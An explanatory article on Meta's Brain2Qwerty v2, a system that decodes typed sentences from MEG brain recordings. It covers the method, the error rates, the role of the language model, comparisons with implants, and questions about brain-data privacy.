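# Meta's Brain2Qwerty v2: "mind-reading" headlines, what the system decodes, and the privacy of brain data

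## What is Brain2Qwerty v2, and what did Meta announce?

Brain2Qwerty v2 is an artificial-intelligence system that reconstructs typed sentences from magnetic recordings of the typist's brain. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, presented it on 29 June 2026. To make the recordings, volunteers sit with their heads in a scanner and type sentences from memory. The system needs no surgery, unlike the brain implants that already let a small number of paralysed people write or speak through a computer.

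### What Meta released

Most people learned of the system from a short Meta blog post, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026). The research itself appears in a twelve-author paper, Zhang, Levy and colleagues' *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026). They recorded nine people for ten hours each with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's weak magnetic field from outside the head, and collected about 22,000 typed sentences. Their model reached an average word error rate of 39% (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the true sentence). Besides Meta's researchers, the authors come from several mostly French universities and institutes, as Road to VR noted in *Meta's Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy*. The recordings took place at the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL) in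 San Sebastián, Spain, according to Wright's *Meta's AI Is Getting Better at Reading Your Thoughts* (2026).

On the same day, *Nature Neuroscience* published the paper on the earlier system, Brain2Qwerty v1. Lévy, Zhang and colleagues' preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding*, had made that work public in February 2025, before peer review. Meta also released the training code for both versions so that other laboratories can train such models themselves.

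BCBL released data only for v1. Its *DECOMEG* collection, about 262 gigabytes, contains the raw brain recordings of the 35 volunteers in the v1 study, with logs of what they saw and which keys they pressed. It leaves out directly identifying material such as structural brain scans and videos. Meta announced no release of the much longer recordings behind v2. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) gives the impression that anyone can download the v2 training data, but the published data is from v1. The two versions are easy to confuse because their papers have nearly the same name and came out on the same day.

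| | Brain2Qwerty v1 | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| First public | February 2025 (preprint), June 2026 (journal) | 29 June 2026 |
| Volunteers | 35, all healthy | 9, all healthy |
| Recording method | MEG or EEG | MEG |
| Recording time per person | about 1 hour with each method | 10 hours |
| Typed sentences | about 5,100 with MEG, 4,000 with EEG | about 22,000 |
| Training code | released | released |
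| Brain recordings | released by BCBL | no release announced |

In its post, Meta claimed that v2's accuracy approaches levels "previously exclusive to techniques that require brain surgery", though that depends heavily on which implant is used for comparison. It also claimed that the system is "capable of real-time sentence decoding". This is doubtful, since The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, a detailed account of the paper, lists real-time use among the things still missing. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues describe decoding from "real-time" MEG recordings, but recording the brain as it works is a lesser achievement than displaying a sentence while someone is typing it.

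### How MEG and EEG record the brain

When nerve cells signal to one another at synapses, ions flow and create a tiny electric current. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) and electroencephalography (EEG) record the effects of different parts of this current, as Hegazy and Gavvala (2022) explain in *Magnetoencephalography in clinical practice*, a primer for neurologists. MEG sensors detect the magnetic field produced by the current inside the cell, which passes out through the skull. The current outside the cell spreads through the surrounding tissue to the scalp, where EEG electrodes measure it as a voltage.

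Neither MEG nor EEG can detect the signal from a single cell. Both work only because large numbers of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, lie parallel to one another and fire together, so their fields add up. Hegazy and Gavvala estimate that about 6 square centimetres of cortex must be active for MEG and more than 10 for EEG. A patch of that size holds millions of neurons, so any model that decodes these recordings is working from the summed activity of many cells.

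The main advantage of MEG over EEG is that brain, bone and skin barely distort magnetic fields. These tissues conduct electricity to different degrees, which distorts the electrical signal that EEG measures before it reaches the scalp. MEG responds best to currents that run parallel to the skull, as they do in the walls of the brain's folds, and poorly to activity on the crowns between the folds, which EEG records well. An MEG scanner produces several hundred wavy lines, one per sensor, which follow the brain's activity millisecond by millisecond. Unlike an MRI scanner, it emits no field of its own and makes no picture of the brain.

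Lévy and colleagues tested v1 on volunteers doing the same typing task with each method, and it got 32% of characters wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. Some of that gap may come from the equipment rather than the physics of the two methods, since the MEG scanner had 306 sensors and the EEG cap had 64. Brain2Qwerty v2 uses only MEG.

Getting a cleaner signal requires an awkward machine. The brain's magnetic field is about a hundred million times weaker than the Earth's, according to *The Role of Functional Neuroimaging in Pre-Surgical Epilepsy Evaluation*. Conventional scanners detect it with superconducting sensors called SQUIDs (superconducting quantum interference devices). The metals in these sensors lose their electrical resistance only within about 10 degrees of absolute zero, so the sensors have to sit in liquid helium at 4.2 degrees above it, as Bonavolontà, Vettoliere and colleagues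 (2025) explain in *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations*. The helium needs an insulated tank, which makes the scanner big. One conventional system, used for comparison in *Helium Optically Pumped Magnetometers Can Detect Epileptic Abnormalities as Well as SQUIDs*, measures 120 by 100 centimetres and weighs around 300 kilograms. Its sensors do not move, so the patient must keep still.

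The whole apparatus stands inside a magnetically shielded chamber because phones, power lines and the Earth itself would otherwise drown out the brain's magnetic field. Ordinary keyboards contain metal springs and electronics that disturb the recording, so for the v1 study Lévy and colleagues had to modify a special one with silver springs. They also dropped one volunteer from the MEG analysis because of a piece of metal.

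Newer sensors called optically pumped magnetometers may ease some of this. They need no deep cooling and can rest directly on the head, which makes a wearable helmet possible. But they still need shielding, as Road to VR points out, and this is a serious obstacle to using MEG at home.

### What a decoder is

A decoder is a trained model that maps recorded brain activity to an output such as letters or words. Lévy and colleagues trained the simplest decoder in the v1 study to tell, from the signal around each key press, whether the volunteer had used the left or right hand. With MEG, it was correct 74% of the time at its best moment, 40 milliseconds after the press, compared with about half for guessing.

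Brain2Qwerty v1 does the same kind of thing with more possible answers. Its authors write the task as a function

$$f: \mathbb{R}^{s \times t} \to [0,1]^C$$

where *s* is the number of sensors, *t* the number of measurements in time and *C* the number of possible keys. With MEG, the input is half a second of signal from 306 sensors at 50 measurements a second, or about 7,650 numbers. The output is 29 probabilities: one for each letter, one for the space bar, one for numbers and one for everything else.

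The model learns what an E looks like in the brain from labelled recordings, which are stretches of brain signal for which researchers already know the correct key. During training, the model receives a half-second window of signal and assigns a probability to every key. A formula penalises it according to how little probability it gave the correct key, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's internal settings, of which v1 has about 400 million, so that the penalty would be slightly smaller next time. Training makes up to a hundred passes through the data, which took Lévy and colleagues around twelve hours on a single graphics processor.

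A model with so many settings could memorise its examples, so the researchers trained v1 on 80% of the sentences, used 10% to check progress, and kept the last 10% for the test. They also put near-identical sentences into the same group, so that the training data contained no close copies of test sentences. A good score on the test sentences is therefore evidence that the model has learned something general about the link between brain signals and keystrokes.

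A decoder can only give the kind of answer it has learned to give, and it gives one for any input. If v1 were given half a second of brain activity from someone daydreaming, it would still return 29 probabilities. It also depends on people willing to lie or sit in the scanner for hours and produce known sentences. According to The Decoder, v2, unlike v1, doesn't need the exact moment of each keystroke, and it passes its uncertain characters to a large language model that forms them into sentences. But v2 also learned from recordings of people typing sentences the researchers already knew.

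### Whom the research is meant to help

Meta presents the work as a step towards helping "the millions of people who suffer from brain lesions that prevent them from communicating". Wright names some of the conditions: anarthria, the loss of the ability to articulate speech; amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles; and locked-in syndrome, in which a conscious person can hardly move.

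Brain implants help a few such patients. Surgeons place electrodes on or in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls voluntary movement, and a decoder turns the signals into text or speech while the patient tries to move. In a 2021 study, a man with paralysed hands wrote 90 characters a minute by trying to write by hand, with 94% of them correct before any automatic correction, according to Dolan's *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (2026). Another man, who has ALS, has held a full-time job with the help of an implant that decodes his attempted speech, according to The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026).

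The implant system most similar to Brain2Qwerty appeared three months before v2. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026) enabled two people with paralysis to type on a QWERTY keyboard using only attempted finger movements. Their decoder needed as few as 30 sentences to calibrate. Each participant had six electrode arrays in the motor cortex, according to the paper's dataset description. The Decoder puts the word error rate of typing implants below 2%, far lower than Brain2Qwerty v2's 39%.

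Implants require brain surgery, which carries a risk of haemorrhage and infection, and they are hard to keep working over long periods. Lévy and colleagues conclude that implants in their present form will not easily reach the large groups of patients who respond poorly or not at all. Existing methods without surgery are slow and tiring. With a typical EEG system, the user stares at flickering symbols, or imagines moving a hand or a foot for seconds at a time, to make a single choice. Decoding ordinary typing from outside the skull would improve on these methods, even if it were much less accurate than implants.

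The people who most need such a system cannot type, whereas all of Meta's volunteers were healthy and actually moved their fingers. Lévy and colleagues acknowledged this limitation for v1, whose training method might suit patients who still have some movement but is "not applicable to locked-in individuals". They suggest that patients might imagine typing instead, or that a future model might work for new people without further training. Jude and colleagues' result is somewhat encouraging because it shows that attempted finger movements produce readable signals in the motor cortex of people with paralysis. Meta's experiments with healthy typists cannot show whether those signals are strong enough to read from outside the head.

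### Two questions about the announcement

Much of the public reaction focused on two questions that had little to do with patients. One was whether v2 is mind-reading, as Wright suggested by calling it "a rudimentary form of algorithmically mediated mind-reading". The other was whether Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising and already holds a great deal of information about its users, should have brain data at all. Answering one question doesn't settle the other, because a brain recording may be sensitive even if nobody can read a thought in it.

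Two terms recur in that debate. Mental privacy is a person's control over access to their thoughts and mental states, including what others infer from brain recordings. Neural data is information from measuring a person's nervous system, though legal definitions differ on how much of the nervous system they cover and how much inferred information they include.

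## What does the system decode, and how?

Brain2Qwerty v2 decodes a sentence that a volunteer has just heard and is typing from memory. One model turns the brain signal into characters, another turns the characters into representations of words, and a language model then writes the sentence.

### One trial

In each v2 trial, a volunteer in the scanner heard a sentence, paused briefly and then typed it without seeing the text, according to the news site The Decoder. The model uses only the brain signals recorded during typing. Over the 90 hours of recording, the nine volunteers typed a sentence roughly every fifteen seconds. *Text Without Typing*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that the sentences were in English.

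The v1 trials were in Spanish, and the volunteers read the sentences instead of hearing them. Lévy and colleagues showed each sentence one word at a time, in capitals, for about half a second per word. A cross then appeared for a second and a half, and the volunteers started typing when it disappeared. They could not correct mistakes. As they typed, they saw a small black square that turned slightly with every keystroke, instead of the letters. The square confirmed that a key had registered without giving them text to follow. If they had followed text, the decoder might have picked up their eye movements rather than activity related to typing.

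The v1 study used only 128 sentences, each five to eight words long, such as *la silla ocasiona las lesiones* ("the chair causes the injuries"). The v2 sentences were far more varied, but in both studies the researchers supplied the sentences rather than having participants type their own thoughts.

Although the research is meant to help people who cannot move, it records people typing. *From Thought to Action* (Zhang, Lévy and colleagues, 2025), a companion study that uses the v1 recordings, explains why typing is easier to study than speech. Speaking moves facial muscles close to the sensors, which disturbs the recording. Speakers also hear their own voices, which makes it hard to separate the brain activity that produces language from the activity that perceives it. A typist's fingers are well away from the scanner helmet, and the experimenters can hide the text from the typist.

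### How v1 used the times of the keypresses

v1 receives the brain signal in half-second windows, each running from 0.2 seconds before a keypress to 0.3 seconds after it, so it needs a log of exactly when each key was pressed. A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the signal, summarises each window as 2,048 numbers. A transformer, the type of network behind modern chatbots, then compares all the windows in a sentence to refine the prediction for each letter. Finally, a simple language model trained on Spanish Wikipedia adjusts the result based on which characters tend to follow one another in sequences of up to nine.

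In one example from Lévy and colleagues, a volunteer typed LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS ("the theories reduce the numbers"). The convolutional network alone produced LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS. Adding the transformer produced LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS, and the language model corrected the remaining errors.

A model given the keypress times could guess letters from the typing rhythm without using brain activity. The v1 volunteers typed about 152 characters a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds, so neighbouring half-second windows often overlap. A network that receives all the windows of a sentence could work out the rhythm from that overlap.

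This worry is plausible, because Jayalath and Parker Jones (2026), in *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text*, found such a shortcut in a well-known method for decoding words that people hear. The method's lead author, Stéphane d'Ascoli, also worked on both versions of Brain2Qwerty. When Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the brain recordings with synthetic signals, the method identified 22.0% of words, compared with 22.3% with real recordings. However, timing alone cannot explain Brain2Qwerty v1's results. Its windows follow the keypresses in the same way with EEG as with MEG, yet it got about twice as many characters wrong with EEG. If it had relied only on timing, the choice of scanner would have made little difference. The comparison does not rule out that timing helped.

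### How v2 finds letters without those times

Brain2Qwerty v2 receives a continuous stretch of signal and locates the letters in it without being given their positions. Its first stage, the encoder, is a convolutional network followed by a conformer. A conformer combines convolution, which is good at finding patterns between neighbouring moments, with the transformer's ability to relate distant ones.

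To train the encoder, the researchers had to penalise wrong letters without knowing when the right ones occurred. Speech recognition has the same problem, since a transcript records what someone said but not when each sound began. *Myovox* (Madishetty, 2026), a report on a similarly designed system that decodes speech from facial muscles, identifies the Brain2Qwerty researchers' method as connectionist temporal classification (CTC).

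With CTC, the encoder divides the recording into short time steps. At each step, it assigns a probability to every character and to a blank symbol, which means no new character occurs there. A fixed rule then turns a string of these symbols into text by merging repeated characters and deleting the blanks. A double letter is kept if a blank separates the two letters.

Suppose a recording had only three steps and the volunteer typed "no". If a hyphen stands for the blank, five strings reduce to that word: *nno*, *noo*, *n-o*, *-no* and *no-*. CTC adds up the probabilities of all five. In general, for a brain signal *x* and a correct text *y*, it computes

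$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi:\,B(\pi)=y}\ \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

where *π* is one possible string of symbols, *B* is the merging rule and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the encoder's probability for a symbol at step *t*. The training penalty is −log *P*(*y* | *x*). It is small as long as the encoder gives high probability to some arrangement of the right letters in the right order, whatever their exact timing.

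Training therefore still requires the correct sentence, but no longer the time of each keypress. This is harder than v1's task because the encoder has to infer how many letters were typed as well as which ones. According to The Decoder, the researchers say it works only because they had ten times more recording per person than in v1, and more varied sentences.

### From letters to a sentence

The encoder produces a rough string of characters and, for each one, an embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the signal behind it. A small neural network called the aligner then converts these embeddings into embeddings for whole words. It groups the characters using the spaces in the encoder's output, then averages the embeddings in each group. If the encoder misses a space, the aligner will presumably merge two words into one.

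The aligner's targets come from Qwen3, a family of language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3 has an embedding for each word, and words used in similar ways have similar embeddings. Training pulls the aligner's output towards the Qwen3 embedding of the word the volunteer was supposed to type and pushes it away from the embeddings of other words. *Text Without Typing* adds that the pull applies only where the encoder got the word right.

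The aligner's input at this stage is the encoder's character embeddings, so it could learn to place the signals of someone typing C, A, R and S near the embedding for "cars" without any trace of the idea of a car in the recording. This stage therefore doesn't show that v2 reads the meaning of words in the brain, although Zhang and colleagues describe fine-tuning language models "to extract semantic representations" in their abstract. The word embeddings may still be useful, because they can preserve information that is lost when the encoder outputs a single letter.

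In the last stage, a version of Qwen3 with about four billion parameters receives the characters and word embeddings and generates the sentence. The researchers adapted it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. They trained one set for each volunteer and averaged the sets. Because the language model generates the sentence word by word, it can produce fluent text that the brain signal does not support.

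The team also used three AI agents, based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, to change the system's code and run experiments to try to lower the error rate. The Decoder reports that the agents clearly beat a standard optimisation method and found several adjustments that helped with every volunteer, such as shorter prompts for the language model. They failed at a more open-ended assignment, in which their extensive changes to the code crashed most of the runs. Meta notes that engineers chose the final training settings by hand.

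| | Brain2Qwerty v1 | Brain2Qwerty v2 |
|---|---|---|
| How volunteers received the sentence | read it on a screen | heard it |
| Language | Spanish | English |
| Input to the model | half-second windows around logged keypresses | continuous signal from the typing phase |
| Characters | convolutional network and transformer | convolutional network and conformer, trained with CTC |
| Words | no separate stage | aligner, trained on Qwen3 word embeddings |
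| Language model | statistics of runs of up to nine characters | fine-tuned Qwen3 with four billion parameters |

### Does it work in real time?

The scanner records in real time, but The Decoder reports that Brain2Qwerty v2 does not yet decode in real time. According to Lévy and colleagues, v1 could not run live because it needed signals aligned to keystrokes and its later stages had to wait for the whole sentence. Brain2Qwerty v2 no longer needs that alignment, so The Next Web is mistaken when it lists the need for exact keypress times among the current system's limits.

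The Next Web also reports that the models produce nothing until the typing has finished. That could be another detail carried over from v1, but it also fits v2's design. The aligner cannot average a word's characters until the word is complete, and the language model starts from the encoder's string of characters. The conformer may also need the full recording, since the standard kind uses later parts to interpret earlier ones. Madishetty used a standard conformer for facial muscle signals and explains that the system cannot output any word until the sentence ends.

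So v2 can't output text until it has the brain signal from a complete typed sentence. The v1 volunteers took less than six seconds on average to type a sentence, and someone with no other means of communication might gladly wait that long. An encoder that used only past signals could respond sooner but would probably be less accurate. When Madishetty replaced an encoder of that kind with one that used the whole sentence, the word error rate fell from about 41% to 26%.

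A live system would also have to recognise when someone is typing. In the experiment, the researchers know when each trial's typing phase begins and pass only that phase to the model. Unlike v1, v2 can use a blank symbol to output nothing, but all the reported results come from periods when someone was typing.

### Why the signal comes mostly from finger movements

Zhang and colleagues attribute the activity that v2 uses mainly to the motor cortex, according to The Decoder. The most detailed evidence comes from Lévy and colleagues' analysis of v1's mistakes. The model tended to replace a letter with one from a nearby key, and the distance between two keys correlated strongly (0.73) with how often it confused them. Key position would make no difference to a decoder that relied on the sound or meaning of words.

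The researchers found the same pattern inside the model. Its convolutional network represents each key as a set of numbers, and they had an algorithm use these numbers to sort the keys into two groups, without giving it any information about hands. The algorithm separated the left-hand keys from the right-hand keys perfectly. When they allowed up to ten groups, the groups still followed the layout of the keyboard, which the network had in effect learned from brain signals.

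Some of the useful signal may come from the sensation of pressing a key rather than the command to press it. Most of v1's time window lies after the keypress, and the simple decoder that distinguished left-hand from right-hand presses was also most accurate just after the press. V1's preprocessing also subtracted each sensor's average level in the 0.2 seconds before the press, so the model's input was mainly the change from that level. Any reliance on sensation could matter for a paralysed patient, who, unlike a healthy typist, may form the command without ever feeling the key.

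Typing errors help separate what people meant to type from what their fingers did. About 4% of keystrokes in the v1 study were wrong, and volunteers typed more slowly around these errors, a sign of hesitation or noticing the mistake. Without its language model, v1 misidentified 38% of correctly typed characters and 65% of mistyped ones. The gap remained when the researchers also removed the transformer, so sentence context cannot fully explain it. In their abstract, they take the typing errors as a sign that decoding also involves "higher-level cognitive factors".

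That conclusion goes further than the result requires. Except where they state otherwise, Lévy and colleagues score v1 against the letter the volunteer should have typed, not the key the volunteer hit. A decoder that followed only finger movements would therefore score worse when a finger went to the wrong key. Hesitation could also blur the motor signal. In their results section, Lévy and colleagues conclude only that decoding suffers when people make inaccurate movements.

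One of the researchers' examples shows how a decoder can recover the intended sentence without access to the intention. A volunteer who was supposed to type EL BENEFICIO SUPERA LOS RIESGOS ("the benefit outweighs the risks") typed EK BENEFUCUI SYOERA KIS RUESGIS, and v1 still returned the correct sentence. The researchers credit the language model. But almost every right-hand letter is one key too far to the left: K for L, U for I, I for O. The volunteer's right hand seems to have slipped sideways while the fingers made their usual movements. If so, the motor signals would have been nearly the same as for the correct sentence, and the language model may have had little to correct.

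### What happens in the brain before a keypress

Activity in the motor cortex is the last stage of a longer process, and MEG recordings also pick up some of the earlier stages. In their companion study, Zhang and colleagues looked for four kinds of information in the v1 recordings: the context of the sentence so far, the current word, the syllable and the letter. They represented the first three as lists of numbers taken from existing language software (GPT-2, an early language model, supplied the numbers for context) and trained simple linear decoders to predict them from the brain signal at each moment.

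Before a volunteer typed a word, information about the context appeared in their brain activity first, then information about the word, the syllable and finally the letter. Syllables were detectable from about half a second before the volunteer began typing the word, and the word's first letter from about 0.2 seconds before. After the word, the letter information faded first and the context last. This order supports an old theory in linguistics that people start from the meaning of a sentence and break it into smaller and smaller units until they reach individual movements.

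The stages overlap a great deal. A keypress lasted about a tenth of a second, but the researchers could detect its letter from roughly half a second before the keypress until more than half a second after. They could detect up to five successive letters at once. This raises the question of how the brain avoids mixing them up.

The pattern representing each letter seems to keep changing. When the researchers tested a decoder at moments other than the one it was trained on, it soon stopped working, even though a newly trained decoder could still find the letter. Successive letters are at different points in this sequence of patterns, so they interfere less with one another. Context changes more slowly than letters do.

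| Level | How long the information is detectable | How long one decoder keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1.1 seconds | 0.28 seconds |
| Syllable | 1.4 seconds | 0.32 seconds |
| Word | 2.8 seconds | 0.36 seconds |
| Context | 3 seconds | 0.78 seconds |

The companion study is the best evidence that these recordings contain information about more than finger movements, but the additional signal is weak. The correlation between the predicted and true numbers peaked at 0.17 for words and 0.13 for context, where 1 would be perfect. Averaged over many trials and people, such correlations are enough to show when the information is present, but they are far too weak to read out a word. Zhang and colleagues also leave open whether the letter signals represent the letters themselves or only the movements for particular keys.

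The researchers also could not determine where in the brain each kind of information arises, as Live Science notes in *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*. Alexander Huth, a neuroscientist at the University of Texas at Austin who was not involved in the work, told Live Science that the team was getting as much out of such signals as current technology allows. Implants can address the question of location more directly. *Temporal structure of the language hierarchy within small cortical patches* (2026) looks for the same hierarchy in recordings from two people with ALS, who had electrodes in the motor cortex and in a frontal region involved in language.

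Even the information about words and context comes from volunteers who had read the sentence seconds earlier and were holding it in memory. The researchers supplied the sentences, so the experiment cannot distinguish planning a sentence from recalling one. The v1 recordings also cover the reading and waiting phases, when the volunteers had the sentence in mind but had not started typing. Lévy and colleagues did not train their decoder on those phases, and v2 also uses only the typing phase.

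## How accurate is it, and how much of the text comes from the language model?

Brain2Qwerty v2 gets about two words in five wrong on average, and about one in five for its best participant. Without its later stages, which include a large language model, it would get more than half of all words wrong on average. The brain signal therefore accounts for most of what v2 gets right. Many of v2's mistakes look like ordinary English sentences because of the language model.

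### How the error rates work

To calculate the word error rate (WER), a program finds the smallest number of changes that would turn the true sentence into the decoder's sentence, then divides by the length of the true sentence:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here *S* is the number of substituted words, *D* the number of missing words, *I* the number of extra words and *N* the number of words in the true sentence. The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula but counts characters instead of words. Meta's "word accuracy" of 61% is 100% minus the WER of 39%.

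The Decoder reports an example from the participant for whom v2 worked worst:

| Typed sentence | cars | are | not | allowed | on | this | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v2's output | had | she | not | fallen | down | the | stairs |

Six of the seven words are wrong and none are missing or extra, so the WER is 6/7, or 86%. The sentence still scores 14% for word accuracy, although none of the original meaning survives. The matching "not" may be a coincidence, or the encoder may have found it in the signal and the language model built a different sentence around it. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with BLEU, another score based on matching words: very common words inflate it even when the meaning is wrong.

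Word and character error rates can differ a lot, because a single wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. The encoder, the stage that reads characters from the brain signal, has a character error rate of 28% and gets roughly 45% of words right. If its errors were spread evenly, it would get only 19% of five-letter words right (0.72^5), so the errors must cluster, leaving some words or whole sentences nearly correct and others badly garbled.

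### What the language model adds

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with the encoder alone and with the encoder plus v1's n-gram model, a simple language model of character sequences.

| Version | Word error rate | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with v1's n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2, with word embeddings and Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

Sources differ on what the 43% in the middle row refers to. *Text Without Typing* gives it as the error rate of v1, but The Decoder and Madishetty describe it as the result of adding an n-gram model to the new encoder. The v1 system had a CER of 32% with MEG in the preprint. The Decoder and InfoQ give 29%, probably from the later journal version.

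V2's character accuracy is similar to v1's but no higher. It is still a real improvement, because v2 reaches that accuracy on far more varied sentences and without the keypress times. V1 was given the time of each keypress, and its volunteers typed only 128 different sentences.

The later stages of v2 lower the WER by 16 points, from 55% to 39%. Out of every 100 words, the encoder alone gets about 45 right and the full system about 61, so roughly a quarter of the correct words depend on those later stages. The simple n-gram model would have lowered the WER by 12 points, and replacing it with the word embeddings and Qwen3 lowers it by only four more.

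Knowledge of English accounts for only part of the 16 points, because the word embeddings are also computed from the brain recording. Madishetty reports that the researchers also tested a version in which the language model received only the encoder's characters. That version improved on the encoder by about six points, which puts its WER at around 49%, worse than with the n-gram model. A likely reason is that an n-gram model can weigh the encoder's second and third choices for each letter, while a language model that receives finished text has only the first.

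The other roughly ten points appear only when Qwen3 also receives the word embeddings. This is good evidence that the embeddings preserve information that the spelled-out characters lose, though not necessarily information about meaning.

These comparisons can't show exactly how much of the text comes from the brain signals and how much from the language model. One reason is that the encoder learned from thousands of English sentences, so it may have picked up which letters tend to follow one another. Some of its 45 correct words may depend on that.

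According to Madishetty, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the quality of the encoder matters most for the final result. Madishetty found the same limit in a system that decodes speech from facial muscles. Adding a language model with seven billion parameters stopped helping at a word error rate of 18.5%, because the correct words were missing from the encoder's candidates.

### Why words improve while characters get worse

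When the language model replaces a misspelled word with the wrong word, CER can rise sharply while WER stays the same. Suppose a volunteer types "road" and the encoder outputs "rosd", which has one wrong character out of four. If the language model restores "road", both error rates fall. If it outputs "house" instead, one word is still wrong, but the output is now four character edits away from "road" instead of one.

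Brain2Qwerty v2 can have the best word error rate and the worst character error rate of the three versions because Qwen3 rewrites whole sentences, which repairs many words but moves others further from what the volunteer typed. The n-gram model changes a few letters at a time, so its errors stay closer to the encoder's output.

Zhang and colleagues consider the word score more important than the character score because communication depends on meaning. They also measured how far the meaning of each output was from that of the true sentence, and The Decoder reports that v2 did best on that too. This is a fair way to judge the system on average, but it does not distinguish errors a reader would notice from ones they would miss.

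That difference would matter to a patient. If a screen showed "cqrs ate nit alowed", a carer would know that something had gone wrong and might guess the sentence. If it showed "had she not fallen down the stairs", the carer might go looking for someone who had fallen. Because Qwen3 was trained to produce correct sentences, such fluent errors are likely when the signal is weak.

This problem is much worse in some other decoders. Wang and colleagues write that current systems for turning EEG into text rely so heavily on language models that they produce fluent text even without a meaningful signal. Brain2Qwerty v2 does not rely on its language model this heavily, because its encoder gets most characters right before Qwen3 is involved.

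Jayalath and Parker Jones show how to test what a language model contributes. Their decoder identifies which of 92 words a person hears and combines the result with a version of Qwen3. They tested it on short sentences a patient might need, such as requests for help or water, using five recordings of each word.

| Input | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Language model alone | 73.8% |
| Brain recordings alone | 74.3% |
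| Brain recordings and language model | 36.6% |
| Brain recordings matched to the wrong words, and language model | 88.3% |
| Random noise and language model | 97.1% |

The language model and the brain recordings each performed about equally poorly on their own, but combining them halved the error rate. The recordings helped with verbs, for example, while the language model helped with common grammatical words. The improvement depended on the right brain signal, since with noise or the wrong recordings, the combination did worse than the language model alone.

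In the same experiment, the WER was 55.2% when the language model was given a generic prompt. It fell to 36.6% on the same brain data when Jayalath and Parker Jones described the task and the patient setting in the prompt. A decoder can therefore look much more accurate when its designers know roughly what people will want to say.

### Did v1 rely on typing rhythm?

Typing rhythm, like language, could make a decoder's use of the brain signal look better than it is. The gap between v1's MEG and EEG results did not show how much v1 gained from that rhythm.

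Jayalath and Parker Jones checked this with a synthetic control, and their result suggests that timing explains little of v1's performance. By contrast, the heard-word method in the same study did almost as well without brain data. This may be because the length of a spoken word helps a lot in identifying the word, while the gap between two keypresses helps little in identifying the letter. V2 does not receive windows aligned to keypresses, so it cannot use this shortcut.

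### Differences between participants

The word error rate averaged 39% but varied widely among the nine volunteers. The best participant's rate was 22%, which corresponds to the 78% word accuracy in Meta's post. Even for this person, v2 got only 28% of sentences completely right.

Meta also states that "more than half" of the best participant's sentences had at most one wrong word. Zhang and colleagues write "half" in their abstract, and The Decoder gives the figure as 47%, slightly less than half. Most likely, Zhang and colleagues rounded 47% to "half", and Meta then changed that to "more than half" in its post. The figure is for the best of nine participants, so a typical participant would have had fewer such sentences.

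*Text Without Typing* also reports a median WER of 47.8% for the combined training method, which is hard to reconcile with the mean of 39%. If both figures describe the same results, the four best participants would have to average less than 30% and the other five around 50%. That is possible, but the 47.8% may instead come from a different version of the system, perhaps one without all the later stages.

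### More data and shared training

When the researchers trained a separate model on each person's recordings, the median word error rate (WER) was 66.5%. Training one model on all nine people's recordings lowered it to 47.8%. This matters for future versions because the brain signals of different typists must have enough in common for one person's recordings to help decode another's.

This does not mean that v2 works for a stranger, because the training data still included ten hours of each volunteer's own recordings. *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (Mantegna, Elvers and colleagues, 2026) argues that a practical system must adapt to a new user from minutes of data. The competition, which asks teams to identify heard words from MEG, shows how hard that is. With about 80 hours of recordings from one person, its reference model picked the right word out of 50 25.6% of the time. For 32 people with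 about 40 minutes of recordings each, a model designed to need little data was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing.

The CER of v2's encoder fell from roughly 50% with 20 hours of training data to roughly 25% with 90 hours, according to *Text Without Typing*. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling of the data lowers the CER by about the same number of points. Going from 20 to 90 hours is slightly more than two doublings, so each doubling lowered the CER by 11 or 12 points.

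The researchers saw no levelling off before they ran out of data. The trend must level off eventually, since continuing it in a straight line would bring the encoder to zero errors at about 400 hours, but nobody knows when. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues suggest only that more data could "partially" close the gap with implants, which is a reasonable reading of the trend.

Collecting hundreds of hours of extra data from many healthy volunteers would be expensive but feasible, whereas collecting that much from each paralysed patient would not be feasible. The gain from shared training is encouraging here, but a proper test would leave one person out of training and then measure how much of that person's data the model needs.

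The number of sensors seems to matter less than the amount of data. The Decoder reports that v2 did nearly as well with half the sensors, which would make a smaller scanner easier to build.

### Is 8% a fair comparison?

Meta's post contrasts v2's 61% word accuracy with "the 8% word accuracy from other non-invasive methods", which makes v2 look more than seven times as accurate as anything before it. The post does not name those methods, but The Decoder mentions an earlier study using functional MRI (fMRI) with word error rates of 92 to 94%. An error rate of 92% matches Meta's figure of 8% accuracy.

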